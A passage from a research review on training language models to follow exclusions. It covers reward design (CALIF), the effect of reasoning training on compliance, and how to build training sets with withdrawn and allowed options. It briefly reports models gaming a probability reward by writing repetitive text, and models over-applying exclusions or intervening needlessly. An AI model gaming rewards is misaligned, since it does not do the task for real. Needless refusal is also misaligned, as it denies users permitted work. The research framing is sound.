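CALIF uses a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each answer, it calculates ℓ, the average log-probability per token that this copy gives the answer when it sees the request without the constraints. It compares ℓ with two limits. The lower one, ℓ₀, is the same measure for an answer the copy wrote with the constraints present, and the upper one, ℓ₁, is for an answer it wrote without them. If v is the share of constraints that an answer satisfies, the reward is

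- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀;
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above 0;
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

The bonus favours answers that still look like a natural reply to the request. The upper limit is there because rewarding high probability without one led the models to write repetitive text.

CALIF may protect quality less well when an exclusion conflicts with a strong default. If the frozen copy uses pandas despite the exclusion, ℓ₀ will be about as high as ℓ₁. A good program without pandas will then probably fall below ℓ₀ and not receive the bonus, though it will still receive the ordinary reward for respecting the exclusion.

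The gains from CALIF extended beyond constraints that a program can check. On three tests that use detailed marking criteria, it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the plain constraint reward beat them in only 14. Changing the task may also help. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) ask models to write a document from an outline, with constraints that apply only to certain sections. They report that training on these tasks is much less prone to this problem than training on IFTrain.

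### Whether training for reasoning helps

Developers often train models to reason at length before answering, usually by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested whether this training makes models worse at following instructions. They added constraints, such as a ban on commas, to 420 maths problems. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested satisfied every constraint in only 50.7% of its answers.

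They also trained four base models in several ways. The clearest effects were in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Answers satisfying every constraint | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuning on long reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8 |

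In the other three models, compliance started at 10% or less and never fell by much more than two percentage points. With 420 problems, differences that small could be due to chance, so the evidence that reasoning training harms compliance comes mainly from one model.

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised compliance in Qwen3-32B from 43.8% to 59.3%, although the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also found that models often attended less to constraints when they reasoned, but found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance.

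Other results show that reasoning can help. In the game of Taboo, gpt-oss-20b avoided forbidden words much more reliably when it could reason first. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, before any further training, passed 23.9% of the tasks in one demanding test with reasoning and 18.1% without. A model can use reasoning to check a constraint, but training that rewards only correct answers does little to encourage this. *STAIF* (2026) describes one method, *Beyond the Trade-off*, that uses reinforcement learning to improve instruction following while preserving reasoning performance.

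### What a training set for exclusions would need

A training set should include exclusions that oppose strong defaults. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a ban teaches the model nothing if every answer respects it or every answer breaks it. If each of n answers has a lapse with probability p, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

With 16 answers per prompt, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' training, the chance that at least one uses the forbidden word is about 28% when p is 0.02 and over 99% when p is 0.3. Forbidding random words would therefore waste much of the training. Researchers have partly tried forbidding things the model is more likely to say. IFTrain forbids words from the user's own request, and Castricato and colleagues wrote conversations that led towards the forbidden subject. The 2,500 prompts in *Semantic Gravity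 Wells* could supply more cases, although they all ask for one-word answers.

The set also needs delayed exclusions, with ordinary work between the ban and a request that could lead the model to break it. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on conversations of several turns, but the constraint always came in the last message. Compared with training on single prompts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's compliance with IFEval's constraints from 85.2% to 90.2% in such conversations, but lowered it from 89.1% to 81.5% on single prompts. Mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of that loss. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, comes closer to the training needed for exclusions because its reinforcement learning covers instructions that last for a whole conversation and uses programs to check conditions such as forbidden words.

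In some training conversations, the user should withdraw an exclusion so that the model learns to stop applying it. Neither Direct Principle Feedback nor Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint data includes such conversations. TriggerBench has test conversations in which the reason for a constraint disappears before the model would have had to act on it, and the model fails if it intervenes anyway. Developers could write training conversations in the same way.

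Finally, the set needs paired cases in which the option is allowed, or the model may learn to exclude too much. Researchers have tried this with mixed results. C3PO's near-scope prompts helped, but Agarwal's two-part reward failed. *ScopeIF* (2026) takes a related approach, training models on constraints that apply only in certain places or under certain conditions.

For "no pandas", a simple reward could use two checks. Let T be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and let U be 1 if it uses pandas and 0 otherwise. The reward would be

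T × (1 − U) while the exclusion holds,

T × U after the user asks for pandas again.

A model that never uses pandas would get no reward in the second case, where the user asks for it, and a model that writes a broken program would get no reward in either case. The user has to ask for pandas, not merely allow it, because otherwise a working program without it would also be a good answer.

Agarwal suggests putting both behaviours into a single training example, which might prevent the model from switching between them. For example, a user could forbid pandas in the importer but request it for the charts, and a program could check each file separately. Developers should also keep some excluded options out of training, as Castricato and colleagues did with their pairs, to test whether the model has learned to follow exclusions or only to avoid particular options.
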